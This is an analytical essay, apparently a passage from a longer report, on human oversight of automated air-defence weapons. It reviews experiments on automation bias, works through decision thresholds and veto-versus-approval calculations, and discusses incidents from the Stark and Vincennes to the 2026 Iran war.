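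*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. When the AI advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

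This is encouraging evidence about military users, but it does not isolate the effect of military training. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar, and got course credit for it. They also got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The adjustment allows for that difference, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

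The experiment also does not show whether the cadets recognised bad advice or were just more reluctant to change their minds. Across all rounds with advice, they changed their answers 14 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because it is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those can have had correct advice. Taken literally, it means that both groups rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. More probably, the count includes rounds in which participants were right from the start and had nothing to change.

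### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reminded participants that mistakes in a simulated drone campaign could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemy and four as civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire, with no time limit.

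The researchers ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and again with 423 online. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published rates, assuming that participants' initial identifications were as accurate in rounds where the robot disagreed as in other rounds. "Rejected" means a participant's final identification differed from the robot's.

| | Laboratory | Online |
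|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Rejected the robot's wrong answers | 34% | 20% |
| Rejected the robot's right answers | 9% | 15% |

Both groups rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, which is the minimum for a useful veto. But they accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. They also reversed their decisions about whether to kill in 62 per cent of disagreements with the robot in the laboratory and 67 per cent online.

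The limited protection came largely from the participants' first impressions, which were right more often than not. When the robot disagreed, the laboratory participants gave up 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken. The online group gave up 70 per cent of their right answers and 62 per cent of their wrong ones, which suggests they had no such sense. However, in Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between participants, both groups held on to right answers more firmly than wrong ones.

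Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". If air-defence operators share this reluctance, they would be less likely to follow a machine's mistaken advice to shoot than its mistaken advice to hold fire. But an operator who thinks a missile is approaching may also be reluctant to hold fire, because holding fire could kill the crew.

In contrast, *Robots in the moral loop*, a more recent field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, reports that none of the participants advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The two results are compatible, because people may reject a machine's moral opinions yet trust it to recognise targets, which is the main task in air defence. Participants' explanations of their choices are also weaker evidence about deference than a count of how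 often they changed their answers.

### Why people stop checking, or stop listening

Operators miss a machine's errors partly because a good machine makes few of them. Checking takes effort, and someone who has checked hundreds of correct classifications has learned that the effort is usually wasted. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

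A more accurate machine can be safer even if its operators stop checking it. Suppose a machine misclassifies ten contacts in 100 and an alert operator catches half of the errors, leaving five. If engineers reduce the machine's errors to two and the operator stops checking, only two remain, but the operator now catches none instead of five.

False alarms have the opposite effect, because people learn to ignore the machine, as the Stark's silenced alarm showed. If an alarm sounds falsely twice a day and a real attack sets it off once in 100 days, someone who assumes every alarm is false will be right 200 times out of 201. Operators also learn more from false alarms than from missed warnings, because they notice every false alarm but may never find out about a threat that passed without one.

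The crew of the Vincennes seem to have overlooked Aegis's altitude readings rather than distrusted them. Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as a case of people rejecting correct automation and say that Aegis had identified an airliner, but Aegis did not identify types of aircraft.

Time pressure may make people more likely to accept whatever the machine proposes. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, describes an experiment with this as its main hypothesis. Participants matched missiles to missions, with tighter deadlines towards the end of the task. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit the hypothesis, since their participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both a time limit and hidden aircraft features, so the extra changes may have had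 little to do with time.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI seem to trust its advice most. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that they changed their answers after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short course on a new system might therefore make operators more trusting before longer experience makes them more critical, but this is uncertain because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned.

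The cadets' experience seems to have made them more attentive to evidence about an adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The comparable civilians responded almost equally to both descriptions. An operator who pays attention to test results knows how far to trust a system in general, but still has to recognise when it is wrong in a particular case.

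In their 2024 report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues concluded that interface design can contribute to the bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. This is consistent with Hawley's doubts about how much training can achieve.

### The same operator with a veto or a required approval

Two equally skilled crews can produce different results if one must approve each shot and the other can only veto it. None of the experiments described here tested the same people under both rules, but a calculation shows how large the difference could be.

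Suppose a computer proposes to fire at a mixture of real attackers and false targets. Operators reject 80 per cent of the false targets and 10 per cent of the real ones if they have time to finish judging them, and do nothing if they run out of time. These rates are invented, and more favourable than those in the drone experiment.

| Targets judged in time | Approval required: attackers missed | Approval required: false targets shot | Veto only: attackers missed | Veto only: false targets shot |
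|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 70% | 37% | 14% | 7% | 44% |
| 30% | 73% | 6% | 3% | 76% |

When operators have enough time, requiring their approval and giving them a veto produce the same results. As time runs short, requiring approval lets more attackers through, while a veto results in the weapon shooting more false targets. At 30 per cent, the operators' judgement has little influence under either rule, because the weapon's default decides most cases.

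Bode and Watts are right that an operator with only seconds to decide cannot think properly under either rule. But the two rules' results differ most when time is shortest, so a commander who expects hurried decisions should consider most carefully what the weapon does if the operator does nothing.

The rule may also affect an operator who has time to decide but is still unsure. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An unsure operator may therefore prefer to do nothing, which spares the target if the weapon needs approval to fire but allows the shot if the weapon fires unless vetoed. Training operators to veto whenever they are in doubt would reduce this difference, but it would also stop more shots at real attackers.

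The aircraft experiment did not exactly match either rule. Participants gave their own answer first, and the researchers reminded them of it before asking whether they wanted to change it. This favoured the human judgement. In automatic mode, the machine's judgement is the default, so operators may defer to it more than the participants did.

### When a person improves on the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 non-military experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. In tasks that required a choice between set options, as a decision to fire does, the combination did worse than the better of the two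 by 0.27 standard deviations.

The average combines gains and losses. When people alone were better than the machine alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the machine was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same experimental design. People alone identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. They suggest that people can tell when to trust their own judgement only when they are good at the task.

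If that explanation is right, a human veto should help most where operators are better than the machine. In the same engagement, a computer may be much better than a person at predicting a missile's path, but a person with outside knowledge may be better at recognising an airliner. This favours having the operator identify the target and the computer time the intercept. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

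The exact scores are now mostly out of date, because the AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. If the pattern holds, giving operators the final say improves results while they are better than the machine at the task, but worsens them once the machine is better. However, the results varied widely between experiments, and few of the tasks resembled air defence.

Showing people an explanation of the machine's answer, or its stated confidence, made no significant difference on average. This seems to conflict with the Canadian finding that information about reliability improved reliance on a rifle aid. The effect may depend on whether the information is accurate and easy to use at a glance, but neither result establishes that.

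The West Point experiment had military participants, but it can't confirm or revise these findings. In both that experiment and the drone experiment, the AI advice was no better than chance, so participants would have lost nothing by ignoring all of it. Both measured how far people follow useless advice, not how well they judge when to follow useful advice, which is what air-defence crews have to do.

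### From the laboratory to a control station

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments formed their own view before they received any advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people think first might reduce overtrust, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures to encourage careful thinking reduced it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not form a view first, because the system had already marked the aircraft as a missile when they saw it. Operators like them may have less independent judgement to weigh against the machine's classification than the volunteers had.

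Laboratory machines are also wrong far more often than a weapon should be. Experiments therefore exaggerate the value of rejecting a machine's advice, even if people check just as carefully when errors are rare. Suppose operators reject 34 per cent of wrong shots and 9 per cent of right ones, as participants in the laboratory version of the drone experiment did with the robot's answers. If half of 1,000 proposed shots are wrong, operators stop 170 wrong shots and 45 right ones. If only ten are wrong, they stop three or four wrong shots and about 89 right ones.

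But errors are sometimes common among the shots that a weapon proposes in war. In 2003, Patriot batteries hit two friendly aircraft and nine ballistic missiles, so about 18 per cent of those targets were wrong. The share among all proposed shots was probably higher, because crews refused to fire at other false tracks. If operators had vetoed shots at the same rates as the laboratory volunteers, they would have stopped, on average, 0.7 of the two wrongful engagements and 0.8 of the nine correct ones. Patriot crews' actual rates may be quite different, but the example shows that even a modest ability to recognise errors can matter when errors are common.

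The volunteers also faced no danger. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures. Greitzer (2009) lists stress, lack of sleep, emotion and poor awareness of the situation among the main causes of friendly fire in past wars. He argues that training must counter anxious soldiers' tendency to see what they expect.

Bryant describes an experiment on this tendency with 28 Canadian reservists, who had no machine to advise them. In 48 encounters in a simulated village, they had to distinguish enemies from friends and neutral soldiers. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they did not become significantly better at recognising real enemies. They mistook harmless people for enemies slightly more often, but this increase was only marginally significant. Still, an actual attack could affect a crew's expectations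 much more than a warning on a screen.

Finally, most of these volunteers worked alone, while air-defence crews work in teams. Even experiments on teams may not fill this gap. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, tested 60 command-and-control "teams", but each consisted of one person and two software agents. A second person can catch an error the first missed, as an officer on the Vincennes nearly did when he suggested the aircraft was an airliner. But a team can also spread an error, as that crew did with the false reports of a descent. Extra people improve a veto only if they examine the evidence themselves and the commander listens to them.

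## How to count the lives saved and lost

Comparing the 37 deaths on the Stark with the 290 on Flight 655 doesn't show whether overriding a weapon saves lives, because neither number measures the effect of the weapon's mode.

If automatic fire had a one-in-three chance of stopping both missiles that hit the Stark, and would otherwise have stopped neither, keeping the weapon on standby led to about 12 deaths on average, not 37. On the Vincennes a person ordered the shot, so the 290 deaths shouldn't be counted as deaths from automatic fire. The totals also depend on luck, since the captain's decision would have been no better if the airliner had carried 30 people. We can't tell from two accidents how often each type happens. A policy that caused one accident like Flight 655 would save six lives overall if it prevented eight attacks like the one on the Stark, but would lose 31 if it prevented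 only seven.

A fair comparison takes the same ship and the same traffic and works out how many people would die, on average, under each policy.

### How sure an officer should be before firing

Take a single contact. Let p be the probability that it is hostile, M the number of people who die if it is hostile and the officer spares it, and F the number who die if it is innocent and the officer fires. Holding fire costs pM deaths on average, and firing costs (1 − p)F. Firing therefore costs fewer lives when

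pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

With F = 290 and M = 37, the threshold is 290/327, or about 0.89. If the aircraft might be a full airliner, an officer should be at least 89 per cent sure that it is an attacker before firing. The threshold varies greatly with the numbers of lives at stake.

| Deaths if an attacker gets through | Threshold if the innocent aircraft carries 2 | Threshold if it carries 290 |
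|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 98% |
| 37 | 5% | 89% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 49% |

The formula casts doubt on Crowe's view that the F-14 label on the Vincennes was not a critical error. An F-14 carries two people, so once the crew took the contact for a fighter, the threshold for firing fell from 89 per cent to 5 per cent, even if the label did not make an attack seem more likely. In the previous month, 125 Iranian military aircraft were challenged and none is known to have attacked, which is consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 2.4 per cent. A gunfight already under way could easily have raised the chance above 5 per cent. If Captain Rogers had been entitled to feel certain that only a fighter crew was at risk, firing might have been justified under the formula. However, if he had allowed a one-in-ten chance that an innocent contact was an airliner, F would have averaged about 31, and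 he would have needed to be 45 per cent sure of an attack.

The formula gives equal weight to the lives of sailors and passengers, but many people would not. Someone who thinks killing a bystander is worse than losing a sailor in battle can multiply F by some weight. A captain who feels a special duty to his crew can multiply M instead. If he values each sailor as much as ten strangers, the threshold for a full airliner drops to 44 per cent.

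It also assumes that a shot always works. If a shot stops a real attacker with probability s and destroys an innocent aircraft with probability h, the condition becomes p > hF / (hF + sM). The two probabilities cancel if they are equal, but an airliner in steady flight is a much easier target than a missile. Armies can badly overestimate s. The Los Angeles Times reports that after the 1991 war the US Army said Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted, then cut the claim to 24 destroyed warheads. The leader of a congressional study thought the best evidence supported between zero and four. If a shot works four times in 47 against missiles and every time against aircraft, the threshold for a contact that might be a two-seat fighter rises from 5 to 39 per cent.

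### A veto applied to ten missiles

Officers choose a mode for a whole watch or a whole campaign, so the comparison has to cover many contacts. All the figures in this example are invented except the deaths per missile, which come from the attack on the Stark. A ship meets ten missiles and 10,000 innocent aircraft. In automatic mode, its weapon stops 80 per cent of the missiles and wrongly hits one aircraft. A human veto would prevent 70 per cent of the wrongful shots, but also 30 per cent of the correct ones.

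| | Automatic | Automatic with veto |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles stopped | 8 | 5.6 |
| Missiles that get through | 2 | 4.4 |
| Deaths from missiles, at 37 each | 74 | 162.8 |
| Innocent aircraft hit, on average | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total deaths if each aircraft carries 2 | 76 | 163.4 |
| Total deaths if each carries 290 | 364 | 249.8 |

On average, the veto lets 2.4 more missiles through, which kill 88.8 people, and saves 0.7 of an aircraft. It therefore saves lives overall only if the aircraft carries more than 88.8/0.7, or about 127 people. With one missile instead of ten, and everything else the same, the extra missiles that get through kill 8.9 people, so the aircraft must carry more than about 13 people for the veto to save lives.

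Each extra missile adds nearly 13 people to the break-even figure. At 23 missiles, this veto would lose more lives than it saved, even if it spared an aircraft carrying as many people as Flight 655. For a two-seat fighter, the veto saves lives overall only if wrongful hits outnumber missiles by more than six to one.

In a quiet strait with airliners overhead and perhaps one attack a year, the veto is worth having because most of the aircraft it might save carry far more than 13 people. In a barrage, the veto loses lives in this example unless airliners are still flying through the battle. They usually aren't, so innocent aircraft tend to carry fewer people when there are more missiles. But a commander can't assume that airliners have left the area. Before the Vincennes incident, the United States had warned airlines about the danger in the Gulf, but few rerouted their flights, according to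 Crowe's review in the U.S. Department of Defense investigation.

The result is sensitive to the invented figures. Two missiles killed the 37 sailors on the Stark, so 37 deaths per missile is on the high side, and halving it halves the break-even figure to 63. The result also depends on the share of good shots the veto loses divided by the share of wrongful shots it prevents. An operator who rarely intervenes can do as well as one who intervenes often if this ratio is the same. In the drone experiment, the laboratory volunteers lost 9 per cent of good shots and prevented 34 per cent of wrongful ones. With those rates, the break-even figure for ten missiles falls from 127 to 78.

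### How many contacts are hostile

Campaigns have differed widely in their mix of hostile and friendly contacts. For 2003, the Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. No Iraqi aircraft flew, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the chance that any given aircraft was hostile was practically zero.

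Those figures cover everything in the sky, but Patriot crews fired at contacts that the computer had classified as missiles, and nine of the 11 they hit were missiles. If Riggs's anonymous sources are right, the computer also classified at least 16 false tracks as missiles, which other crews refused to shoot. Counting those would lower the share of real missiles to a third, which is still far above the 5 per cent threshold for a fighter, assuming a missile would kill 37 people.

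The two shootdowns killed three airmen, so firing on all 11 targets led to fewer deaths than firing on none if the nine missiles would have killed more than three people in total. It is unclear whether they would have. The U.S. Army stated in 2004 that Patriot "undoubtedly saved many lives" but gave no estimate. The Army may well be right, since one missile could have hit a crowded camp, though the Iraqi missiles that got through killed no coalition troops.

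The error rate also depends on whether you count flights or observations. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in every 20,500. But each of the 60 units could observe the same aircraft many times, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations in the millions. Per observation, the error rate was around one in a million or lower, which would look very good in a test report. Two accidents are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, because chance could produce two if the true rate were anywhere from about one in 5,700 flights to one in 170,000.

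The Red Sea campaign had a very different mix. By January 2025, after 15 months, American ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025), which covers the same briefing, reports that ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells in "380 separate engagements". Since 220 and 160 add up to 380, that number is probably a count of rounds. The admiral who gave the briefing said that ships were using about two rounds for each incoming missile, which would mean the ships fired at about 190 targets.

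In the same campaign, the Gettysburg shot down one American jet. At 400 hostile weapons for each friendly aircraft hit, the break-even figure in the invented example would be about 5,000 people, more than any aircraft holds. The figure is that high partly because the example assumes 37 deaths per weapon, far too many for a typical drone. At one death per weapon it falls to 137, which is still too high to justify a veto to protect a fighter crew. However, the Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, and the public record doesn't give the mode for most of the other engagements. The 400-to-one ratio may therefore result from human decisions, and automatic fire could have done better or worse.

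### How many people a missile or drone kills

The 2026 war with Iran gives a better idea of deaths per weapon. The United Arab Emirates detected 262 ballistic missiles, eight cruise missiles and 1,475 drones from 28 February to 10 March, according to its defence ministry's figures in *Six fatalities and 122 injuries reported as UAE intercepts missiles and drones* (Ata, 2026). Two missiles and 90 drones fell on its territory, and the attacks killed six people. That is about 0.065 deaths per fallen weapon, hundreds of times fewer than on the Stark.

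The average hides large differences between targets. On 1 March a single Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, as many people as died from all 92 weapons that fell on the Emirates in those 11 days. According to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. Those deaths belong in a count of what air defence failed to stop, but not in a comparison of automatic and manual fire, because neither an automatic weapon nor an alert operator can shoot at a drone that no sensor has detected.

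Hitting a friendly fighter also kills fewer people than the number of seats suggests, because crews can eject. The six friendly jets that went down over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003, over the Red Sea in 2024 and over Kuwait in 2026 carried 11 people, of whom three died, an average of 0.5 per aircraft. With F at 0.5 and M at 0.065, the threshold is 0.88. That is almost the same as for Flight 655 and the Stark, even though F and M are hundreds of times smaller here, because the threshold depends only on their ratio.

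This is a weaker case for caution in 2026 than it was in 2003, because there are far more incoming weapons. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, had flown more than 11,000 combat flights by 28 March 2026, according to its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The Emirates alone had engaged 507 ballistic missiles, 24 cruise missiles and 2,191 drones by early April, according to JNS's *UAE has ‘engaged’ over 500 Iranian ballistic missiles, 2,100 UAVs*. That is about four American combat flights for each incoming weapon, compared with more than 4,000 in 2003. The comparison is crude, because many of those flights were over Iran and the count leaves out airliners and other countries' aircraft, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

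*Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (Gulf Times, 2026) quotes the secretary-general of the Gulf states' joint council as saying they had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones by 10 June. Suppose a human check could have protected all six crew members of the three F-15Es that went down over Kuwait. At the Emirati death rate, if the check had let through more than 92 of those 7,000 weapons, or 1.3 per cent, they would have killed more people than it could save. A check on slow drones might stay within that limit, since operators have minutes to look at them, but a check on ballistic missiles probably wouldn't. If a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot the jets down, as the reports suggest, a veto over ground-based weapons would not have protected the crews.

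The Emirates also show how fast the mix can change in one place. In the first 11 days of the war, the country faced about 160 incoming weapons a day. After a ceasefire on 8 April, the next alerts came on 4 May. The next genuine alert came 69 days later, on 12 July, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE confirms missiles detected outside borders, situation stable after alert* (2026), with only a faulty alert in June in between. Khaleej Times' *UAE ministry releases footage showing air defence systems in action* (2026) reports that the following alert, for two missiles on 18 August, caught residents off guard. Automatic mode would have offered almost no benefit for most of that summer, but a commander who chose the mode from the previous month's average would have had the wrong setting on the days when genuine alerts came.

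### What leaves no trace in the record

A count of accidents leaves out most of the times a human decision saved someone. On the night the Gettysburg shot down one jet and narrowly missed another, its crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to an article on Ubiratã Online. The third case is public only because investigators were already examining the two shots, and there would have been no inquiry if the crew had held fire all three times.

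The U.S. Fleet Forces Command summary of that investigation lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that people who should have challenged the mistake did not. Investigators can identify such a failure after a jet is lost, but nobody counts the times when a sailor spoke up and the captain listened.

If 100 ships each left a gun in automatic mode for 1,000 hours and hit nothing friendly, that would be good evidence that the accident rate is below about three in 100,000 hours. No navy publishes such hours, so they are missing from the record too, and the public hears about automatic fire almost entirely when it goes wrong. These two gaps bias the record in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the published cases which is larger.

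Even complete accident figures would mislead, because crews choose the mode to suit the danger. Suppose a fleet has 100 dangerous days and 100 quiet ones, and its crews use automatic mode on 90 of the dangerous days but only 10 of the quiet ones.

| | Deaths per day, automatic | Deaths per day, human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous days | 4 | 6 |
| Quiet days | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average over all days in that mode | 3.61 | 0.69 |

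Automatic mode is safer than manual mode on dangerous days and no worse on quiet ones, yet its overall death rate is five times as high because crews use it mostly when they are under fire. The way crews choose between modes can also make automatic mode look safer than it is. If captains switch to it only after clearing the sky of friendly aircraft, it will appear to cause fewer wrongful engagements than it would in ordinary traffic.

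### How the Stark may have affected the Vincennes

Counting accidents one by one also leaves out the possibility that one contributes to the next. After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which Crowe's review of the Vincennes describes as clarifying their authority to protect themselves against an aircraft or ship that showed hostile intent. The new rules stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding and had "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people". Every arriving ship, including the Vincennes, got a briefing on the rules, and Crowe writes that self-defence was constantly on the minds of commanders and crews.

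An officer who hears repeatedly that he must protect his ship, a year after 37 sailors died on a ship that didn't fire, will probably give M more weight and demand less certainty before shooting.

But the revision seems to have changed what the rules emphasized more than what they allowed. Admiral Sharp had found that the old rules already allowed the Stark to defend itself before it was hit. According to the analysis in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, "authority, however, does not equal expectation". Before the attack, American commanders in the Gulf worried mainly about mines and political incidents, and rashly shooting down an Iraqi jet would have been one. If that is right, a change of emphasis could have mattered even though the Stark's captain already had permission to fire.

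The revised rules alone did not make captains shoot, although they may have made it more likely that one eventually would. On 2 July 1988, the day before the shootdown, the USS Halsey warned away what Crowe calls a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. The captain of the Sides judged Flight 655 harmless, and Rogers himself held fire at first.

Crowe mentions the rules in defending Rogers, but he calls Iran's actions "the proximate cause" and doesn't claim that the rules caused the shootdown. Other circumstances he lists, such as the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the short time, could have led a captain to fire even under the older rules. As the country's most senior officer, Crowe also had a reason to present the decision as required by the rules.

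The count depends heavily on how much the revised rules raised the chance that a captain in Rogers's position would fire. If they doubled it, about half of the 290 deaths, or 145, are attributable to them on average. If they raised it by a tenth, the figure is about 26. One shootdown is not enough to tell how large the effect was. A full account would also have to subtract the lives of any sailors whom the new rules protected. The evidence supports the claim that the attack on the Stark contributed to the Vincennes shootdown, but not the stronger claim that it caused it.

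### The data for a real estimate

A reliable estimate would need records of which mode each weapon was in and for how long, every contact it tracked, every shot that a person ordered or stopped, and what each contact turned out to be. The US Navy probably has much of this data already. TWZ reports that ships in the Red Sea sent terabytes of data ashore after an engagement, and that analysts could process it within 48 hours, down from about 40 days at the start of the campaign.

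Engineers could then replay the recorded tracks through the weapon's automatic logic and count how often it would have fired at contacts that proved to be friendly. The replay tests both policies on the same traffic, so crews choosing the mode to suit the danger wouldn't bias the comparison. It would be weaker evidence about missiles, since nobody can be sure that a shot the ship never took would have hit. Faults outside the weapon would also complicate the replay. The War Zone reports that IFF problems like the Gettysburg's also affected other ships, so a replay with the repaired software might show fewer mistakes than the crews faced at the time.

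Exercises are another source of data. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an evaluation in March 2000, and that another exercise in April 2002 included simulated engagements of friendly forces. To turn those mistakes into a rate, researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft took part, what mode the batteries were in and how many false targets the crews rejected.

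The most direct test would use simulators. After Patriot trials in 2004 and 2005, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote that evaluating a whole battalion required simulators connected to the real equipment and loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Researchers could randomly assign crews to automatic fire, a veto or required approval, give them all the same attacks, and vary the share of hostile contacts from almost none to a barrage. That would measure the share of good shots a veto loses and the share of wrongful shots it prevents, both of which the invented example had to assume.

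Estimates of deaths per weapon would still have to come from wartime records, sorted by the type of weapon and what it hit, because an average across strikes on empty desert and crowded barracks would be too high for the desert and too low for the barracks. Governments hold these records but release little of them. For example, the Army's report on the Port Shuaiba strike is nearly 400 pages long, but the copy described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* is heavily redacted.
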